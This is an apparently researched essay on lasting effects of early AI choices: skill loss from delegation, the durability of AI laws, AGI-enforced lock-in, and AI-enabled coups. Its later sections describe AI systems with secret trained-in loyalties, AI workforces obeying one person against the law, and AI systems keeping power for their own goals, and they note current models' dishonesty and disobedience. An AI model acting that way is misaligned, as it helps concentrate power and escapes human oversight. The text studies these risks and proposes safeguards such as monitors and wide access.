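People may also lose skills they already have. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects several examples. Students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 scored 17% lower than others on later exams without it. Doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find growths in the bowel found 21% fewer when working without it. But students whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers showed no decline, so the effect depends on how people use the AI.

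Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process. Let H be human skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of work that people hand over to AI. Then

rate of change of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning, which needs practice (1 − D) and is easier for people who already know something (H), and the second is forgetting. α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and the small number ε lets people learn from almost nothing. If D is held fixed and the speeds are those Park and colleagues estimated from school mathematics scores, skill settles at about 0.70 when people hand over half of the work, 0.30 when they hand over 70%, and less than 0.01 when they hand over 90%.

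In the full model, delegation isn't fixed. People hand over more work when AI is better at it than they are, so lower skill leads to more delegation, which lowers skill further. In simulations, human skill stays above 0.8 when AI reaches 80% of expert ability, but falls to 0.59 when AI reaches 85% and to 0.16 at 90%. Requiring people to do a fifth of their work without AI raises skill in the 90% case to 0.31. Park and colleagues conclude that a society that delegates a skill for ten years might need centuries to recover it.

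Nobody has observed such a threshold or an irreversible loss, and Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis. They estimate how fast people forget from one measurement each for students, bowel specialists, pilots and users of satellite navigation, and a curve with one adjustable number can always pass through one point. In their larger test, their model fits 102 national mathematics scores from 2003 to 2022 well, but the test uses the spread of the internet in place of AI. By their measure, GPT-4 had already reached 86% of expert ability in March 2023, although they accept that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in real work.

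The claim that the loss is irreversible is the least convincing part. Every surgeon was once unable to operate, and learned from people who could. In the model, ε has to represent all such teaching, and Park and colleagues set it at 0.01. When they raise it to 0.25, recovery takes 28 units of time instead of 78. Whether a profession can recover a skill therefore depends a good deal on whether it still has teachers and training programmes. In AI research, most of the people who learned to write code and run experiments without agents are still working, so companies and universities could preserve these skills fairly cheaply now, but it would be harder after those people retired.

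### If AI does the research

How human researchers were trained might matter much less if AI systems take over most AI research, as some developers expect within a few years. Companies that relied on agents would depend less on what their junior researchers had learned, and imprinting would affect fewer people as the profession shrank.

But today's practitioners are building those systems. They choose the training data and tests, and they decide which results to trust. A model trained on engineers' code and their ratings of its answers may copy their habits more faithfully than any student would, including habits they don't know they have. If such models then help train their successors, the habits could spread as they do in the bottom rows of the table, with no new generation of people to question them.

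However, developers can retrain a model in months, while a profession may take decades to change its practices. A bad habit in an AI system could be quite easy to remove once somebody notices it, but noticing it requires people who can judge research without asking the system that produced it.

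## Whether the first AI laws set the pattern

Unlike a profession's habits, which last only as long as people teach them, a law stays in force until somebody changes it, so the first AI laws could outlast the first practitioners. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) argue in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that today's rules and institutions "will shape AI trajectories for decades". But governments have already changed several of those rules, some before they took effect, which gives early evidence about which parts of a first law last.

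### How a law gathers defenders

Political scientists speak of *policy feedback* when a policy changes politics in ways that affect its own survival. Courts are one source of it. The first judges to interpret a vague law have a fair amount of discretion, but later judges usually follow them, and companies plan on the assumption that they will.

Governments also appoint people to enforce a law, and those people come to know it better than any alternative. Germany has put its Federal Network Agency in charge of supervising the European Union's AI Act, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), although many of the Act's duties won't apply until December 2027 or later. Stix (2021) writes in *Foundations for the Future* that governments surprised by events often turn to existing institutions, because that can be quicker than building new ones. An agency's original remit can therefore limit the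 response to a problem its founders never considered.

Companies may start to defend a rule once they have paid to meet it. A testing rule might cost a company $10 million to set up and $1 million a year to follow. Repeal would save the company $20 million over ten years if it came before the company had spent anything. After set-up, repeal would save only $10 million and would spare new competitors the set-up cost. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. If paying to meet a rule does lead companies to defend it, the rule should be easiest to change between its passage and the day it takes effect.

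Finally, legislators copy one another. Kenya's 2019 data protection law, for example, closely follows the EU's. Definitions are especially easy to copy, and companies that operate in several places want the same ones everywhere.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem for anyone trying to steer a new technology. Early on, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

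The dilemma isn't always a reason to act early. If a bad rule does as much harm as a good one does good, a legislator who is 60% sure that her rule is a good one can expect, on average, only a fifth of a good rule's benefit. If waiting five years would make her 90% sure, she could expect four fifths of whatever benefit a good rule could still bring. Leaving aside any harm done in the meantime, waiting is better unless rules lose more than three quarters of their effect in those five years.

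Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Two American laws show how much the ease of correction can vary.

### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that the online service Prodigy was legally the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory message because it screened and removed posts. Congress wrote Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) to overturn that ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*. The section bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

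In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred lawsuits against online services over any of a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to withdraw a post. Other courts widely adopted this broad reading, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains, and used it to dismiss claims about negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking as well as defamation. The law thus came to protect Google and Facebook, which did not exist when it was passed.

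Members of Congress introduced dozens of bills to amend Section 230 between 2019 and early 2024, but none passed. Congress last amended the section in 2018, when it removed protection against some sex-trafficking claims. *What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2025) counts ten more proposals in the first few months of 2025. That December, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would repeal the section.

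Policy feedback explains part of this, since whole industries now rely on the protection. The 1996 text also stays in place because its critics haven't agreed on a replacement. Democrats mostly object that the law lets harmful content spread, while Republicans object that it lets platforms remove conservative opinions.

The text of Section 230 has lasted better than its effect. In August 2026 another appeals court ruled that the law gives companies a defence against liability but not immunity from being sued. In *section 230*, a series of posts defending the law, Masnick and Beadon argue that its main value was in getting weak cases dismissed early, and that courts have been eroding it for three or four years. Without the law, the First Amendment would still have protected many of the same editorial decisions, though courts would have taken longer to dismiss cases. Passing Section 230 therefore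 made less difference than its long life suggests.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A 1938 US law required drug companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. A company could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within a set time.

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly because of high prices. By June 1962 his opponents had gutted his reform bill. Then Americans learned about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Congress passed a much stronger bill within three months, with no votes against it in either chamber.

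Companies now had to prove that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies, and wait for the agency's approval. This was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug's problem was safety and the old law had already kept it off the American market. Congress used the proposals that Kefauver's staff had ready, but dropped his limits on drug patents, which had little to do with the disaster.

The new standard also applied to older products. The FDA commissioned a review of some 3,400 drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, and found about a thousand of them ineffective. So the industry's investment under the old rules did not protect it for long, while the 1962 standard of proof is still in force.

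### Policy windows

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain the difference. Kingdon thought governments make major changes when three things coincide: people see a problem as urgent, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood is favourable. He called such moments *policy windows* and observed that they usually close quickly.

In 1962 all three were present. Section 230 has many critics, but they have not agreed on a proposal. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable under consumer protection laws. MLex's *US Sen. Durbin calls to end Section 230* (2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin, a sponsor of the bill to repeal Section 230, used the verdicts to call for the bill's passage. Lawmakers also disagreed that year about how to protect children online. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA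 stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, the House passed a bill by 266 votes to 117, but the main Senate sponsors of a rival bill rejected it because it left out a duty of care, and one senator then blocked a quick vote on the rival bill because it included that duty.

Kingdon's account explains the past better than it predicts the future, because it is easy to say a policy window was open once a law has passed. It still gives people who expect an AI disaster a practical reason to write proposals beforehand, since Congress may adopt whatever is ready.

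### Which parts of the first AI laws have lasted

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places duties on developers of general-purpose models. It also regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

The EU's high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, McGuire, Duffy and colleagues expected them to take full effect then, and Colorado's broad AI law to take effect in June. Instead, an EU amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official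 reasons were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026, before it took effect, with one based mainly on notifying people.

Both changes fit the prediction that a rule is weakest before it takes effect. Few companies had finished paying to comply, and many of the officials who would have defended the duties weren't in place yet. Colorado dropped many of its testing requirements, whereas the EU kept its high-risk category and mostly postponed the deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU has only given itself more time.

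The delay could still have permanent effects. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards (a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities). Companies therefore have an extra 12 to 16 months to launch products that may never have to comply. Legislators can instead apply new rules to products already on sale, as the FDA's review of old drugs shows.

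### Tracing one number

The compute threshold, which determines how large a training run has to be before a law applies, has spread further than the high-risk duties.

| Rule | Threshold (operations used in training) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶, and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed |
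| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | In force for general-purpose models |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Before the House of Representatives |

President Biden's order introduced the 10²⁶ threshold in October 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. President Trump revoked the order and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but later laws in California and New York used the same threshold. New York modelled the final version of its law on California's, including a limit that reserves the main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. So legislators seem to have copied the number, at least within the United States. The EU chose a threshold ten times lower. If frontier training compute grows 3.55-fold a year, as Nesov estimates, a leading developer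 would reach the EU's threshold less than two years before the American one.

Other parts of California's law have spread too. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, plans to reintroduce a bill with the same three elements, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Illinois, by contrast, regulates a use of AI. Since January 2026, it has required employers to disclose when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

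The threshold may be spreading because it is convenient, not because it is good. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model trained in 2026 can match one trained in 2023 with 1/27 of the compute. Training a system as capable as those the 2023 order was meant to catch would then take only about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, below even the EU's threshold.

### Pre-emption and the next Congress

A federal law could still override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them. President Trump then told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these attempts has produced a statute.

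The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It applies only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. That change would matter a good deal for whether the first state laws last, because California's law could then remain the strictest standard that developers have to meet. Under the original text, Congress would take over these areas, although its law would still copy California's threshold.

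*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and that more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. In Kingdon's terms, there is now a widely recognised problem, a draft bill and a friendlier Congress. But the president can veto the bill, and Democrats will have only about 259 of the 290 House votes and 56 of the 67 Senate votes needed to override him. Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't accepted her changes, and the window could close while the two parties argue about pre-emption.

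### Promises instead of laws

For now, the main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page accord commits the companies to internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and review by an independent board committee. The president called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

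CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can at least check whether the companies meet these dates.

Anthropic's changes to its safety policy are a reason to doubt that companies will keep such promises when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. In 2023 the company pledged to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Companies can rewrite such promises when competition gets harder, which is when the promises are most needed. This is a single case, but Anthropic had presented itself as unusually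 committed to safety, so other companies' promises are probably not much firmer.

SB 53 partly turns promises into law, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law probably would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge.

The accord could influence later laws more than it affects how the companies behave now. A company that already pays an outside auditor has less to lose from a law that requires one, and may even want its competitors to face the same cost.

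### Countries that did not write the first rules

Most countries will decide whether to adopt rules that others have written. Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, together with 35 speeches and official statements from 2023 to 2026. They rated all 13 strategies high for emphasis on development but six low for attention to safety. When governments discussed risks, they mostly mentioned disinformation, privacy and bias, and seldom the concentration of power or dependence on foreign technology.

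Iluobe and Selvan fear "governance dependency", in which rules made elsewhere shape African AI systems without reflecting African needs. For instance, safety tests designed for rich countries may not work well in other languages or with unreliable infrastructure. They say only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, where members develop such tests.

Their study is good evidence of what governments emphasise in public, but it doesn't test whether early rules lock in. The ratings are also the researchers' own, and a strategy may not reflect what a government does in practice. They rated Ethiopia's strategy medium-high on safety but rated its speeches low. A country that waits can see how the EU's high-risk duties work before copying them. This helps only if foreign companies and lenders haven't already made the choice for it by building their systems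 to somebody else's rules.

### Acting early without making mistakes permanent

Supporters and critics of early AI rules often both assume that those rules will last. The evidence so far supports this for definitions and reporting duties, but much less for expensive requirements. That weakens both sides' arguments, because a bad rule for high-risk AI systems may be easier to remove than critics fear, and a good one may give less lasting protection than supporters hope. Once such rules take effect, however, both their benefits and their mistakes should become harder to undo.

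Early rules that produce information are easier to defend than those that prescribe a design. Legislators can learn from incident reports what is going wrong while they can still respond, which reduces the ignorance behind Collingridge's dilemma. If the reports turn out to be useless, the main loss is the time spent preparing them.

A *sunset clause*, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it, is a more general remedy. It creates a scheduled policy window. Every five years, for example, Congress has to renew the fees that fund American drug reviews, and it has used the renewals to update drug law. In a statement from her office, Harriet Hageman, a Republican member of Congress who wants to reform Section 230, calls it "legislative malpractice" to grant broad powers without a sunset clause.

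The value of a sunset clause depends on how well legislators choose which laws to renew. Suppose a law expires every five years, and legislators renew good laws 90% of the time and bad ones 50% of the time. Good laws then last 50 years on average and bad ones 10. If legislators can't tell good laws from bad ones, the clause shortens the life of both equally.

A sunset clause also gives power to whoever would gain if the law lapsed. The Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2025) presents the planned repeal of Section 230, two years after the repeal bill's enactment, as a way to get technology companies to negotiate. Critics reply that small platforms would suffer most if no replacement passed. A sunset on a safety rule would instead give power to developers, because they could wait for the rule to expire.

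The length of pre-emption also matters. A draft House bill from June 2026 would have limited pre-emption of state laws on AI development to three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That is short for a statute, but Fiefia objects that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold before the states could act again.

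A *review clause* is milder because it requires someone to reconsider a rule but leaves the rule in force. The European Commission can change the Act's compute threshold without new legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Legislators can ignore the advice, but if they revise the 10²⁶ threshold, other states will have to decide whether to follow California again.

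## How a temporary lead could become permanent power

Legislators can revise the first AI laws only while nobody has the power to stop them. So far, everyone with that kind of power has eventually lost it. Rulers die, and their heirs want different things. Subjects rebel, foreign armies invade, and new inventions upset the existing order. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that AI could remove all of these causes of change, perhaps within decades. A group that got ahead briefly might then stay ahead for good. This would require permanent rule to become technically possible and somebody to get far enough ahead to impose it.

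### A constitution with an AI to enforce it

The mechanism that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman develop in *AGI and Lock-in* is a constitution enforced by an AGI. Suppose that one country, company or alliance dominates the world and wants some set of rules to last forever. In MacAskill's summary, it would take four steps:

1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
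2. It gives the AGI the means to do so. The AGI could run the country itself, or all police and military robots could obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases. They would also stop anyone from building disloyal robots.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check the working versions, whose weights change as they learn.

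Earlier founders had nothing like the fourth step. American judges still disagree about what the framers of the Constitution meant, and MacAskill compares reloading the AGI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them.

The third step takes few resources and is very effective. If each of ten sites independently had a 10% chance of burning down in a given century, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. The true risk would be higher because a war could destroy several sites at once, but the AGI could replace lost copies quickly.

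Nobody can reliably do the first step yet. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, lists dishonesty and disobeying instructions among the faults of current models. But failing at this step wouldn't necessarily prevent lock-in, because an AGI that had learned a distorted version of the constitution might preserve the distortion just as faithfully.

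The fourth step could fail if the copies diverge. After a few centuries of learning, the working copies might be so much more capable than the original that the original could no longer check whether they were loyal. A ruler could prevent this by limiting how much the copies learn, but only a ruler without rivals could do so safely.

One country could also set up such a system within its own borders, and two countries could use one to enforce a treaty. Each country would have to verify that the other's police and military AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of neural networks than anyone has today.

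### Choosing successors and keeping out rivals

Rulers who never died would have less need for a constitution to preserve their power. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Mortal rulers could get a similar result by designing their successors. After AGI, most new minds would probably be AI systems, and somebody would choose their preferences. A dictatorship might therefore design citizens who sincerely supported it, and it would then need little surveillance.

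People could also make their values permanent this way without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. MacAskill suspects moral progress may depend on new generations in the same way. If so, well-meaning people could end moral progress by making sure their successors agreed with them.

Outside rivals would disappear if one power ruled the world. They would also matter less under *defence-dominance*, when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches favoured defenders for a while, until attackers found ways around them. MacAskill thinks a future advantage for defenders could be permanent if it lasted until *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which nothing important is left to invent.

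MacAskill's main example is space. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first can keep them, and the first claims could come soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy. This is the most speculative of the mechanisms, since nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend.

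### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler doesn't need all of this technology at the start. Suppose a world government is fairly secure for ten years and uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, then uses those 20 years to secure the next 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*, after the speed a rocket needs to avoid falling back to Earth.

If p₁ is the chance of losing power in the first period, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on, then

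chance of never losing power = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Suppose the chance of an event is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one. The chance that it never happens is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, which settles at about 0.81. If the chance of the event stays at 10% in every period, this product shrinks towards zero. The periods in the table double in length, from 10 years to 20, 40 and so on.

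| Periods | Years since the start | Chance of still ruling if the risk halves each period | If the risk stays at 10% a period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 30 | 86% | 81% |
| 5 | 310 | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | about 10,000 | 81% | 35% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 81% | 12% |

In the halving case, more than half of the total risk falls in the first ten years, so opponents have their best chance then. Even a government with a 50% chance of falling in the first period would still have a 29% chance of ruling forever if the risk halved each period after that.

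The last column falls toward zero very slowly, because each period is twice as long as the one before. A 12% chance of lasting ten million years is close enough to permanent for most purposes. By contrast, a government with a 10% risk of falling in every decade has an even chance of falling within about 66 years. Power can therefore be close to permanent if the risk per year keeps falling, even if it never reaches zero.

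History gives little support for assuming that a temporary lead would become permanent power. MacAskill lists many rulers who tried to entrench themselves, which is good evidence that people with the opportunity would try again. Some succeeded in destroying their opponents. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But the Khmer Rouge purged Cambodia ruthlessly and still lost power to a Vietnamese invasion in under four years. People who believe a regime could reach escape velocity must therefore expect AI to make each year in power more useful for securing the next than it was for the Khmer Rouge.

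If AI does change it, the decisive period could come well before anyone can build an AGI-enforced constitution. It might be a few years in which one group becomes secure enough in its power to still be in charge when the technology arrives. MacAskill thinks it may already be possible to reach this escape velocity. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal values into the institutions that follow.

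That example applies the idea too broadly. If liberal values last forever only because the United States wins a race some 250 years later, then the founders left nearly all the uncertainty to be resolved by the race. An early period is decisive only if it makes later success likely, rather than just possible.

### Whether change would really stop

Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century partly because of lock-in, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, though he linked to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a fuller argument, but it is much better at explaining how a regime could defend itself than at showing that nobody inside the regime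 would want to change it.

MacAskill expects that people will be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his faith. Some preferences would prevent their own removal, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting to. But people could also use the technology to change their values faster than ever, in ways no ruler had planned. New kinds of minds could also want things their designers never considered.

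MacAskill accepts that a dictator might also think for a long time and decide to give up power, but he doesn't think this is very likely. A dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees, and people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, objected that several immortal powers with conflicting values would compete, and natural selection would keep changing the outcome. Defence-dominance would prevent conquest, but some powers could still grow faster than others or win over their neighbours' citizens. Binding treaties might stop that too, if every power signed one. The case for lock-in therefore looks much stronger for a single world government than for a world divided among several powers.

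### How long leads last now

MacAskill thinks that during an intelligence explosion even a small lead could soon become decisive, large enough for whoever held it to found such a government. So far, though, small leads in AI have mostly stayed small.

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the longest lead in recent years, topping the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts the next 17 leading models through June 2026, and each stayed on top for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

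This makes the race look more open than it was, because companies often overtook their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, which kept the company ahead for more than six months. By the scores in Epoch AI's table, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, apart from about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. But many of these leads were too small to mean much. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far inside the margin of error.

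Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also close behind. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at around three months in October 2025.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

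These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of this difference may come from tests that make open models look worse than they are, because testers often run them through outside companies, which may not run them well. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. Still, much of what the leading company's products can do today will probably be available to everybody within a year.

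### What an intelligence explosion would do to a lead

If the leader and its rival improve at the same steady rate, a four-month lead stays modest. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, roughly the recent pace, a rival four months behind has a little under half as much as the leader. But if AI research accelerates until effective compute grows tenfold a *month*, a rival following the same path four months later has one ten-thousandth as much.

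Bostrom calls a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world a *decisive strategic advantage*. Rivals can often prevent one by combining. Two companies with 30% of the world's AI compute each can together outmatch a leader with 40%, but not a leader 10,000 times ahead. The leader might also stop selling access to its best models. Competitors could then no longer train on those models' answers, which is one way they keep up now.

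If the acceleration is only a growth spurt, the same arithmetic gives the leader a large but temporary advantage. Suppose the spurt lasts two months and growth then returns to tenfold a year. The leader ends the spurt with about 150 times as much effective compute as its rival and keeps that advantage for two months. Then the rival has its own spurt, and two months later it is back to a little under half of the leader's effective compute.

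A two-month lead might be enough for the leader to keep pulling further ahead in software. But to gain lasting power, it would have to turn better algorithms into weapons, robots or political control before its rival caught up, and factories take much longer than two months to build. The rival might also steal the model weights, which would quickly end the lead.

A temporary lead in AI could cause a war instead of producing stable rule, even if the lead was never decisive, because a government that feared falling behind might attack first. Barak sketches a future in which the United States and China develop their best models in secret, each frightened by rumours about the other. One side comes to believe that it has a large but temporary advantage, and is tempted to attack before that advantage fades. He also notes that nuclear powers could be tempted to use their weapons before AI-designed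 defences made those weapons useless.

### Coups

People don't need to be ahead of foreign rivals in AI to seize power in their own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take power. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of frontier AI companies, and they don't expect established democracies to be safe from such coups.

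Even dictators now rely on soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, as a summary of *AI-enabled coups* points out, and these people can refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues identify three main dangers:

- **Loyalty to one person:** an institution's AI workforce obeys whoever runs it, even against the law.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone trains a hidden allegiance into a model, and the army or government later puts it to use.
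- **Exclusive access:** a few people have AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons that is far better than anyone else's.

In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (2025), Davidson describes how a coup might happen. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the government, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on his power without fighting. Barak gives the example of a tax agency staffed by AI systems, which wouldn't leak to the press or resign if the government told them to go after its opponents.

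Nobody has attempted such a coup, so the only evidence is reasoning about what AI could do. Davidson and colleagues also assume AI systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking. Given that assumption, the argument is fairly convincing, because it depends more on who gives the orders than on a huge technological lead. If an army gradually replaced its soldiers with AI, human soldiers could lose the power to refuse orders long before any intelligence explosion.

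The plotters would also take a serious risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that they would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and would have few people to help control those systems. If the systems had goals of their own, they could keep the power for themselves.

One remedy is to train models to refuse to take part in a power grab. Barak thinks this would not be enough on its own. A model inside a classified facility sees very little of the outside world, so it may not be able to tell a power grab from a legitimate order. Armed forces also want systems that follow predictable rules. Barak would rather give legislators, courts and journalists strong AI, and use AI monitors to read secret documents. The monitors could see more than human inspectors because operators could erase the monitors' memories afterwards. This oversight works only if the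 people in charge give the overseers access, so a country would need to set it up before anyone had a reason to resist.

### When safety measures concentrate power

During an intelligence explosion, governments would have good reasons to strengthen their control. If anyone with a laptop could get help designing a virus, widespread surveillance might save millions of lives. But MacAskill points out that the same surveillance would help those in power stay there. An emergency measure meant to last ten years could become the first step towards permanent power, even if nobody intended it.

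Barak worries more than most that a temporary lead could become permanent power. Restricting the best models to governments and trusted companies lowers the risk of misuse but gives a few people an advantage. A pause in AI development could protect today's leading companies from competitors, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Very intrusive inspections to enforce a pause could also concentrate power.

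He still wants governments to impose narrow restrictions aimed at measurable dangers, and would keep a verified pause as an option. He was pleasantly surprised that a plan from the AI Futures Project combines controls with open research and wide access to AI. His preference for wide access suits OpenAI, which sells access to AI, but the conflict he describes is real.

The open-weight lag is a good example of this conflict. AISI values it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But during those months, whoever controls the closed models has abilities that nobody else has, so a longer lag also gives them more power. Governments could reduce that power without losing the preparation time by deciding who gets early access. If courts, legislators and several competing companies had access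 along with the security services, the lag would still protect the public, but no single group would have the best models to itself.

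## When governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

A government can decide who gets the best AI models only if it can keep them from everyone else. Barnett asks how long governments will have that kind of control, and whether the major powers could still stop frontier development if they came to think that continuing it was too dangerous. They might lose the ability before they wanted to use it, because companies keep selling chips and improving algorithms in the meantime.

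### What restraint would involve

Barnett assumes controls based on a treaty that he and three co-authors proposed in 2025. States would ban training runs above a compute limit. They would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and inspect one another. People could keep using existing models, which would make the ban less burdensome. A government that only wanted to slow AI down, or to verify that developers used certain safety methods, would need much the same monitoring.

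The controls focus on training because running a model takes so few chips. If a model needs 100,000 chips to train and eight to run, the chips from one training run could run copies in 12,500 different places. To prevent the model's use, inspectors would have to find every small site running a copy, rather than the one enormous site needed to train it.

Governments can't rely on deleting a dangerous model either. Developers spread many copies across their chips during training and save more along the way, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants the ban in place before anyone trains such a model.

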